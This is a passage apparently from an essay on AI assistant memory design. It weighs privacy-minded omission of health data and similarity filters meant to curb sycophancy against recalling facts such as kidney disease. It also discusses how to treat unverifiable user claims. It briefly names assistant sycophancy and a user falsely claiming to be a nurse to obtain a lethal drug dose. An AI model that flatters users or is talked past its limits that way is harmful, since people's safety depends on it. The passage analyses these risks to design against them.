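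This design conflicts with some of the protections described earlier. A memory that leaves out health information by default, as Claude's does, may contain no record of the kidney disease. Even if the record existed, a similarity filter strict enough to suppress most sycophancy would probably discard it. Medical facts could bypass the filter, but they are among the facts users may least want an assistant to keep.

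The assistant usually can't verify such facts either. If it believes a user who falsely claims to have kidney disease, it gives an unnecessary warning, but if it believes a user who falsely claims to be a nurse and asks for the lethal dose of a drug, someone could die. A developer could accept unverified facts when they make the limit stricter and ask for more evidence when they relax it, though real nurses would then sometimes have to look elsewhere. For the question about magnesium, the assistant could ask whether the user has kidney problems before recommending a supplement.
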